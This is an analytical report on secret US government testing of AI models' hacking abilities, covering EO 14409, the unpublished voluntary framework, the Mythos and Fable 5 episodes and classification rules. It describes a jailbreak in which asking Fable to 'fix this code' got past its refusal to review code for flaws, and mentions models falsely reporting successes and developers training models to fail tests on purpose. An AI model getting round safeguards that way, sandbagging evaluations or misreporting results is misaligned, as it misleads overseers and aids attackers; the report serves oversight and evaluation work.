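# Oversight of classified government assessments of AI threats to infrastructure

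## What the US government now tests in secret

The United States government tests advanced AI models, mostly in secret, for their ability to break into computer systems. Power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks run on software. A model that can find an unknown flaw in that software and write code to exploit it could help an attacker shut down a service, or help the owner fix the flaw first. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of this ability, and other developers have since released models with similar abilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

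A classified finding is an agency's secret conclusion, based on such tests, that a model can or cannot do something dangerous. Officials can act on it, for instance by asking a company to delay a model's release, but most of the engineers who could judge the tests will never read it. Anyone who wants to check a finding has to know how the secrecy works and which official decided what.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

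The basic rules come from President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of December 2009. The order sets three levels of classification, based on how much damage to national security officials could reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who first applies the label must be able to describe the damage.

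A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To see a particular item, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has decided the person requires that item for authorised government work. Need to know can be the harder condition for an outsider hoping to check a finding, because the agency that produced the finding has a large say in who needs to see it.

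Intelligence agencies also restrict material about their sources and methods as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and an official must approve each reader for each compartment separately. The military and some other departments use special access programmes in a similar way. So a computer scientist with a Top Secret clearance may still not be allowed to read a test report from the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency at the centre of the new testing.

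Only original classification authorities can decide that a fact is secret. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing. Many more people classify derivatively. Anyone with a clearance who quotes or summarises secret material must carry its markings over into the new document. In an AI testing programme, one senior official would normally decide that the pass mark, for example, is Secret, and every analyst who later mentions it would copy the label. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a company's own tests of its model stay outside the system unless the company runs them for the government or hands control of them over.

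### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers the testing programme in less than two pages.

As a first step, Trump gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The officials are the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, as well as the president's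 science adviser and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers can score one model against another. Section 3 doesn't describe the tasks or require any test against the control systems of a power station or a water plant. It mentions critical infrastructure only later, as a beneficiary of early access to the models.

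The same officials then set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define. The Congressional Research Service pointed this out to Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It added that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical benchmarking, and with what resources.

The text is unclear about what the director of the NSA decides. After a sentence covering the tests, the threshold and the sharing of assessments, it assigns "such a determination" to the director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Defense One, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, took this to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI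 Safety* (2026), took it to mean that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interpreted it as the power to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Under the first two readings, the director rules on each model. The director must consult the other officials, but they cannot veto the decision.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result, since the agencies share it only "as appropriate". The NSA needs little, if any, help from a developer to test a model that is already on sale.

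Participation becomes voluntary at the next step. Under a framework that the agencies were to design with the developers, a company can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early, partly in order to protect critical infrastructure.

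Under the order, the 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government's period can end well before the public launch. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead described the 30 days as a period before public release, and other news accounts are similar.

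Nothing in Section 3 of Trump's order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. A general clause near the end prevents the order from creating any right that can be enforced in court against the government, so a developer that disputes its label has no remedy under the order.

Section 3 does not require agencies to report results to Congress, publish a summary or let anyone outside the named agencies examine the tests. It also provides no way to appeal a finding. Existing oversight bodies keep their powers, which come from Congress and which the president cannot cancel by executive order. But they will have to request information, because the order does not require any agency to send it to them.

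### The testing centre that had to stop publishing

The government was testing models well before June. The main tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that the Biden administration had founded as the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best public description of how such testing works. Developers often provide a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what it is able to do without them. Specialists from other agencies may join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. The May agreements, which came a month before Trump signed the order, also allow for testing in classified environments.

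NIST wrote that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. Several later accounts wrongly said that CAISI had published 40 evaluations. It did publish some, and Budd's letter cites two, from September 2025 and May 2026, both on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that a DeepSeek evaluation found the model behind in areas including accuracy, security and cost efficiency. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

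On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

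In May, before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. After the order, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He supported the NSA's part in the testing and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He described a direction to cease publication, whereas the *Journal* had reported a pause. The difference matters because a pause tied to implementing the order might have ended in August, when the framework was due.

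### The framework stays unpublished

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day officials went through the text in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to release the text. Officials also told the developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. That exclusion covers the voluntary access programme, but Section 3 puts no such limit on the NSA's own benchmarking, and an agency that wants to test an open-weight model can download it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models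 remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still not public by 10 September.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the government's secret AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the White House cyber and science offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The first batch of records came quickly and ran to 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) could report little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussion.

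After that the group narrowed its request to a few items, chief among them the framework itself, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the government refused all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and the fullest account of it is on a small news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). With its letter the government sent a list that describes each withheld record without revealing it. There are 30 records, 60 pages in all:

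- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before release.

The government gives three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberation and legal advice. On national security, the letter states that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That wording is close but not identical to the test for Top Secret, and Bot Mutiny reports no classification level. The claim also goes further than Trump's order. In Section 3, he called the benchmarking process classified, but he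 did not use that word for the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies take part. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, are the most informative part of the list. If the descriptions are accurate, officials were treating at least one model as covered, and clearing partners to use it, five weeks before the framework was finished.

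### Where things stood in December 2026

The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in an NSA press release (2026) dated 20 October, when CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on what to do when a model under test acts outside its user's intent, for example by getting into a system it has no permission to use. CAISSI also worked with the company Scale on a chemistry benchmark, which Scale published in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November, CAISSI asked for public comment on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model, as NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

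All of this concerns methods of testing, not how named models performed. It remains unclear whether CAISSI may publish results for named models again. A separate NIST programme that began in July will not fill this gap soon, because its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

The NSA has said little in public about its own part. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August that "we want access to all the models" and that the agency was talking to the leading developers. He did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully running. Kosiba promised that humans would check the NSA's work with AI, but he meant checking whether it complied with surveillance law and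 internal rules, not whether its tests of models were sound.

Reviewers should know that the NSA, which rules on how dangerous a model is, may also want to use it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to Defense One, the *New York Times* reported in August that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

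The most recent account suggests that the testing now has more force than the word "voluntary" implies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources, so the claim is hard to assess. There is a precedent, since the administration used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. But Section 3 gives nobody the power to reject a model, so if VandeHei is right, either the companies gave way when officials asked or the government relied on some other law.

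VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models. If that were true, no other part of the government could repeat its tests. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations suggest that the gap between the NSA and other agencies is smaller, at least for models that developers are willing to share. The White House is not a very independent check on the NSA, because the head of its AI task force, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA.

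### Who might check a finding

Several bodies outside the testing programme could in principle look at its results. The most direct check would be cleared external reviewers, who are experts from outside the assessing agency given a clearance to examine one piece of its secret work. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. These are non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for one government sponsor. JASON is a standing group of mostly academic scientists, many with clearances, who have studied technical questions for the government since 1960. The NSA and the departments that share the testing work each have an inspector general, an internal official who audits and investigates the agency and reports to its head and to Congress. The Government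 Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could examine how the agencies run the tests, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. The congressional committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces can demand secret briefings and documents, and they control funding for the tests.

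## Stating exactly what a secret finding claims

Before anyone can check a classified finding, they need to know exactly what it claims. Suppose an agency concludes in secret that "this model can disrupt water utilities". An official might take this to mean that hackers could use the model to cut off a city's water. The testers might have meant only that it got into a laboratory copy of a utility's network after they gave it a password. The sentence combines five claims:

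- what the model did in the test;
- what access, tools and human help it had;
- how closely the replica system, a copy of a real control system or network built for testing, matched real ones;
- whether an intrusion would cause physical harm;
- how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

A finding can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Checking them also requires different experts, since someone who can judge hacking logs may know nothing about pumps.

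### What evidence to ask for

A checker should first establish what the model did. Finding a flaw in a program is easier than writing code that exploits it, and getting into a network is easier than taking control of a pump, but a loose summary may describe any of these as "breaking in". The checker should ask for the complete logs, the exact version of the model, the scoring rule and proof that the testers wrote the rule before the test. The number of attempts also matters a great deal, because a model that succeeds on 17% of its tries will breach about 85% of systems if it gets ten independent tries at each and the testers count any success. The checker should also look for evidence from the target itself, such as a changed setting, because models sometimes report successes that never happened.

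Testers often give a model a head start, either to save time or to study one stage of an attack. This is reasonable, but the result then applies only to attackers who can get the same start. The checker needs a list of everything the model was given, such as passwords, network maps and hacking tools, and a record of each time a person stepped in. The checker also needs to know whether the safeguards were on, because CAISI often tests versions with weakened safeguards, which may do far more than a customer could get out of the product on sale.

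A water utility usually has an office network for email and billing, and a separate control network where small industrial computers run the pumps and valves. A replica may make the test too easy for the attacker by leaving out the staff who would notice an intruder, or too hard by running newer software than most utilities have. The checker should ask for a comparison between the replicas and a sample of real sites, covering the age of the equipment, the software versions and the defences in use. It also helps to know who chose the designs, and whether the 40 replicas in a test are 40 different systems or four designs each copied ten times.

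Hacking tests alone cannot show whether an intrusion would cause physical harm. An intruder in the control network may be able to stop a pump, but staff may restart it by hand, and a full storage tank may keep the taps running in the meantime. The checker should ask for an engineering analysis that traces the effects of a particular command on a particular type of plant and estimates how many people would lose service and for how long. The finding should also define "disrupt", which could mean anything from a day without billing to unsafe drinking water.

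The last claim needs a comparison, because without one a checker can't tell whether the danger is new. The agency should have run the same tasks with skilled people using ordinary tools, and with older or freely downloadable models. Some records of human performance already exist, at least for military networks. In 2018 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, drew on more than 50 cybersecurity assessments of military commands and services and nearly 70 other test events.

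### An invented example with 40 water systems

In this invented example, an agency builds 40 replica water systems and gives a model a working password for each control network. The model breaches 34 systems, or 85%. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. This range shows how far chance alone could have moved the result if the 40 replicas were a random sample of similar systems.

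The agency's experts then make two estimates. They judge that a real attacker has a 10% chance of getting the starting access that the test granted, and that a breach has a 20% chance of causing physical effects. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of attempts that end in physical effects:

0.10 × 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.017, or about 1.7%.

So a headline figure of 85% falls to about one attempt in 60. Most of the uncertainty in this result comes from the experts' estimates, as changing a few inputs shows.

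| Change to the example | Attempts ending in physical effects |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Breach rate of 71%, the bottom of the interval | 1.4% |
| Breach rate of 93%, the top of the interval | 1.9% |
| Starting access 1% of the time | 0.2% |
| Starting access 30% of the time | 5.1% |
| Physical effects in 5% of breaches | 0.4% |
| Physical effects in 50% of breaches | 4.3% |

A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend more of it checking the 10% and 20% figures than the test logs. Testing another 400 replicas would narrow the interval around 85% but would not improve the other two figures.

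The multiplication assumes that real systems are no harder to breach than the replicas. It also assumes that the 85% holds for utilities where attackers get a password, and the 20% for those they go on to breach. This second assumption could easily be wrong, because a utility that is careless with passwords may be careless about everything else.

Suppose half of all utilities are weakly defended, and their three chances are 18%, 95% and 35%. For the other half, the chances are 2%, 75% and 5%. The averages are still 10%, 85% and 20%. But if attackers try both groups equally often, about 3.0% of attempts end in physical effects, nearly twice the original answer.

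The 1.7% is also the chance per attempt. If an attacker tries 100 utilities and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one physical effect is about 82%. A model could therefore raise the danger by letting attackers make more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. It might also help attackers steal the password, in which case the experts' 10% is too low.

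Showing what the model adds also requires a comparison with skilled hackers working without it. Suppose such hackers, starting with the same password, breach 28 of another 40 replicas. By the same calculation, 1.4% of their attempts would end in physical effects, against 1.7% for the model, and with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. If they breached only four, the figure would be 0.2%, and the model would make an attempt more than eight times as likely to succeed.

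A careful agency might write: "Starting with a password for the control network, the model breached 34 of 40 replica water systems. We estimate that about 2% of real attempts would have physical effects, mainly because few attackers would obtain such a password." A checker can test each part of this statement and tell the measurement from the judgement.

### Senator Warner's account of an NSA test

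On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a secret test of Anthropic's Mythos model at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner's source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Rudd was not there to explain the finding. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations.

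Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. *The Economist* quoted him on 14 June, and a week later people on social media were sharing the quote as proof that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, responded on X on 21 June. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* quotes his response, "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think." Joshi said he had quoted Warner accurately but should have added caveats, because the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". The word "surely" suggests that Joshi was inferring this. His correction is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence about how the NSA ran the test.

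Two days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together. Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, the official said, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

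The two accounts differ on what the model did. Warner described break-ins, while the official described finding weaknesses. Warner's "almost all" also implies a count, but nobody has said how many systems the testers tried or what fraction the model broke into. It is also unclear which version of the model they used. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was already using Mythos, so the testers may well have used the earlier Preview version rather than Mythos 5, which came out two days before the hearing.

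Neither Warner nor the official described what access the model started with or what human help it had. Agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so someone probably had to give the model a way in that an outside attacker would not have. It is also unknown whether the targets were live networks or copies. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post, calls replicas "the credible reading" but cites no source for this. The owner of the systems is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* attributes them to the NSA, but Warner had said only "our" systems.

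Neither account mentioned physical harm. A break-in at an intelligence agency could expose secrets, which is serious, but it would be weak evidence about whether a model could stop a water pump.

Warner's phrase "not in weeks but in hours" makes a comparison that bears on what the model adds. It sounds like a contrast with human testers, though he did not say whose weeks he meant. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which Britain's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. This public evidence that Mythos was ahead of other models makes a strong NSA result plausible but does not confirm this one. To establish what the model adds, a reviewer with a clearance would need the test report and any written material Rudd used to brief Warner.

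### The order of 12 June 2026

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending their own software. Fable 5, which anyone could use from 9 June, had strong safeguards against hacking, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block suspicious requests.

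*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest chronology. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials and then with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Soon after 5 p.m., a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

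#### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about the risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter asserted that risk without giving evidence. According to Bloomberg's report, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter did not explain why the limits were necessary.

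Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported an unnamed senior official's claims that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which group or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company, according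 to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

No public evidence shows that the NSA test was the reason for the order, although some news coverage treated it as the hidden reason. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, but its story, as Herrera and Nolan summarise it, concerned who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given access to about 50 more organisations than the 111 on the officially approved list, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The NSA test may also have influenced officials, but nobody has produced a document or a named witness connecting it with the order.

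#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

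Anthropic had also shown Amazon's paper to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, gives the clearest public description of the test. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used a series of manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

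Moussouris believed she was the only outsider who had read the paper. She was well qualified, but Anthropic had picked her, and the administration did not see her as neutral. Kahn relays a report that an official called her a "radical Democrat".

#### The five questions applied to the order

Moussouris says the model repaired faulty code and people did much of the remaining work. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes a slightly more worrying case, in which the model itself produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Neither account describes anything close to the full cyber abilities the official claimed. But Kahn explains that a repair can still be useful to an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

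The test used pieces of code, not a replica of a bank or a power station, and neither account mentions an attack on a working network, so the test can't show how Fable would perform against one. The public case for the order also didn't rely on physical harm. The letter's argument depended on who might obtain the models. Checking that claim would require intelligence about attempts to get access, which a hacking test can't provide.

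The main dispute was over what the models could do that others could not. An administration official told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that other models did not meet the standard Mythos had set. Anthropic reported that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws as Fable, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Both sides could be right, because the official compared other models with Mythos, while Anthropic compared them with what the jailbreak had brought out of Fable. Only Anthropic's comparison is relevant to whether the jailbreak made Fable more dangerous than models already on sale.

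About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories knew from their own work what other models could do, but only Moussouris had read Amazon's paper. Anthropic itself disagreed with the letter's assessment, maintaining on 30 June that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

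#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was partly right, because Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, rather than CAISI, announced this, and the post does not give CAISI's methods or scores.

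Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. The four proposed criteria are how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easily someone could discover it. Anyone checking a finding of any kind should ask the first two questions.

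#### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could read the order once Bloomberg had published it on 16 June. Anyone with access to other models could also test Anthropic's general point by giving them code with known flaws and seeing whether they repaired it. An exact repeat would require Amazon's paper, which Anthropic had shared with Moussouris only in private. Outsiders also could not check the suspected Chinese access or CAISI's results.

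Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sought more information in a letter dated 18 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk and an explanation of the technical evaluation. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that they also wanted to know whether Anthropic's models differed in ability from other AI tools.

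Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). So there may be no joint assessment for an investigator to request. It would be more useful to ask the Commerce Department which documents Lutnick had when he signed the letter, and whether any of them reported a test by the NSA.

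## Deciding which parts must stay secret

The NSA's report on Mythos is almost certainly classified, unlike Amazon's paper on Fable, which belongs to a private company. The president's secrecy rules, with their legal tests and appeals, cover only classified information.

A classified report on an AI model usually contains some material that could help an attacker and some that could not. Anyone who wants officials to publish part of it has to separate the two, often sentence by sentence.

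### Why officials keep test results secret

The record of a successful test can double as instructions for an attack. When testers have a model attack a replica water plant, they pick weaknesses worth exploiting and log every command that works. A criminal who obtained the log could repeat the attack with a weaker model, or without one.

The flaws may also go unfixed for years. A phone maker can send out a repair within days, but a water utility may have to stop a pump to update the computer that runs it, and the company that built the computer may no longer exist. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) normally makes historically valuable records public after 25 years, but it lets an agency head hold back information that would reveal "current vulnerabilities of systems, installations, or infrastructures".

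Publishing the tasks would make the test unreliable. A developer that knew them could train a model to fail them on purpose, so that it stayed below the threshold for a covered frontier model but kept its other hacking skills. An honest developer might train on the tasks by accident, because material on the internet tends to end up in training data, and a later model could then pass from memory. Publishing the pass mark would also help a dishonest developer by showing how many tasks the model had to fail.

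Results can also reveal how well the government defends itself. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticises the programme but accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the NSA published scores for each type of attack but left out one well-known technique, a foreign intelligence service might guess that American defenders were not looking for it.

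Developers also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Companies join the early-access programme voluntarily, so one that feared leaks could stay out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the voluntary framework requires high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them.

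### What the critics would publish

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that evaluations should not give attackers useful information. He would prevent that with "specific, targeted restrictions" and publish the definitions and criteria. In his view, a government evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. People have little reason to trust that opinion if they don't know who the evaluators are, what they assumed or what they concluded. They may also suspect that officials cleared or blocked a model based on its maker's political connections.

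Hickok compares the testing with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, regulators publish criteria or take public comments, and courts or independent experts can later examine the records. Small AI companies and academics can't tell what the secret threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Trump's order leaves freedom-of-information law in force, and Protect Democracy has used it, though with little success so far. Hickok therefore goes too far when she writes that nobody can seek the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests.

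Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would change who does the testing. The act would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

The critics have a particularly good case on the voluntary framework, which Trump's order does not call classified. On 3 August a White House official defended withholding it anyway, saying that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

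The next day Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Londoño had asked for the definition of "state of the art", but there may be none to publish. Such vague wording could hardly help an attacker, although the classified threshold may be more exact. Secrecy has also inconvenienced the companies involved. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

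Test results are harder to judge. If the government announced that a model already on sale can write working exploits, criminals would learn little they could not find out by trying the model themselves. But an announcement that the model had broken into nine out of ten hospital networks might lead some of them to target hospitals. The case for secrecy is generally stronger for facts about a particular target than for facts about the model or how officials judged it.

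### The tests in Executive Order 13526

Obama's 2009 order on classification is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government, relied on it in guidance issued on 17 August 2026, and ISOO's list of notices up to November shows no replacement. A president could change the rules without Congress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains that classification rests almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information the main exception.

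Only an original classification authority can decide to classify information, and only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The information must also belong to at least one of eight categories, and the official must reasonably expect its release to damage national security in a way that he or she can describe.

Two of the eight categories cover most AI tests. One is "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures" and similar things, and the other is scientific, technological or economic matters. Information in either category must relate to national security. A third category, intelligence methods and cryptology, could cover how the NSA runs its tests. Almost any finding about a model's hacking ability fits one of these, so the categories will rarely settle a dispute over what must stay secret.

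The requirement to describe the damage is more useful to a checker, who can ask what a particular sentence would let an adversary do that they couldn't do already. A good answer might be that the sentence identifies a flaw that 200 utilities have not repaired. An answer such as "It concerns AI and hacking" is inadequate because it only repeats the category.

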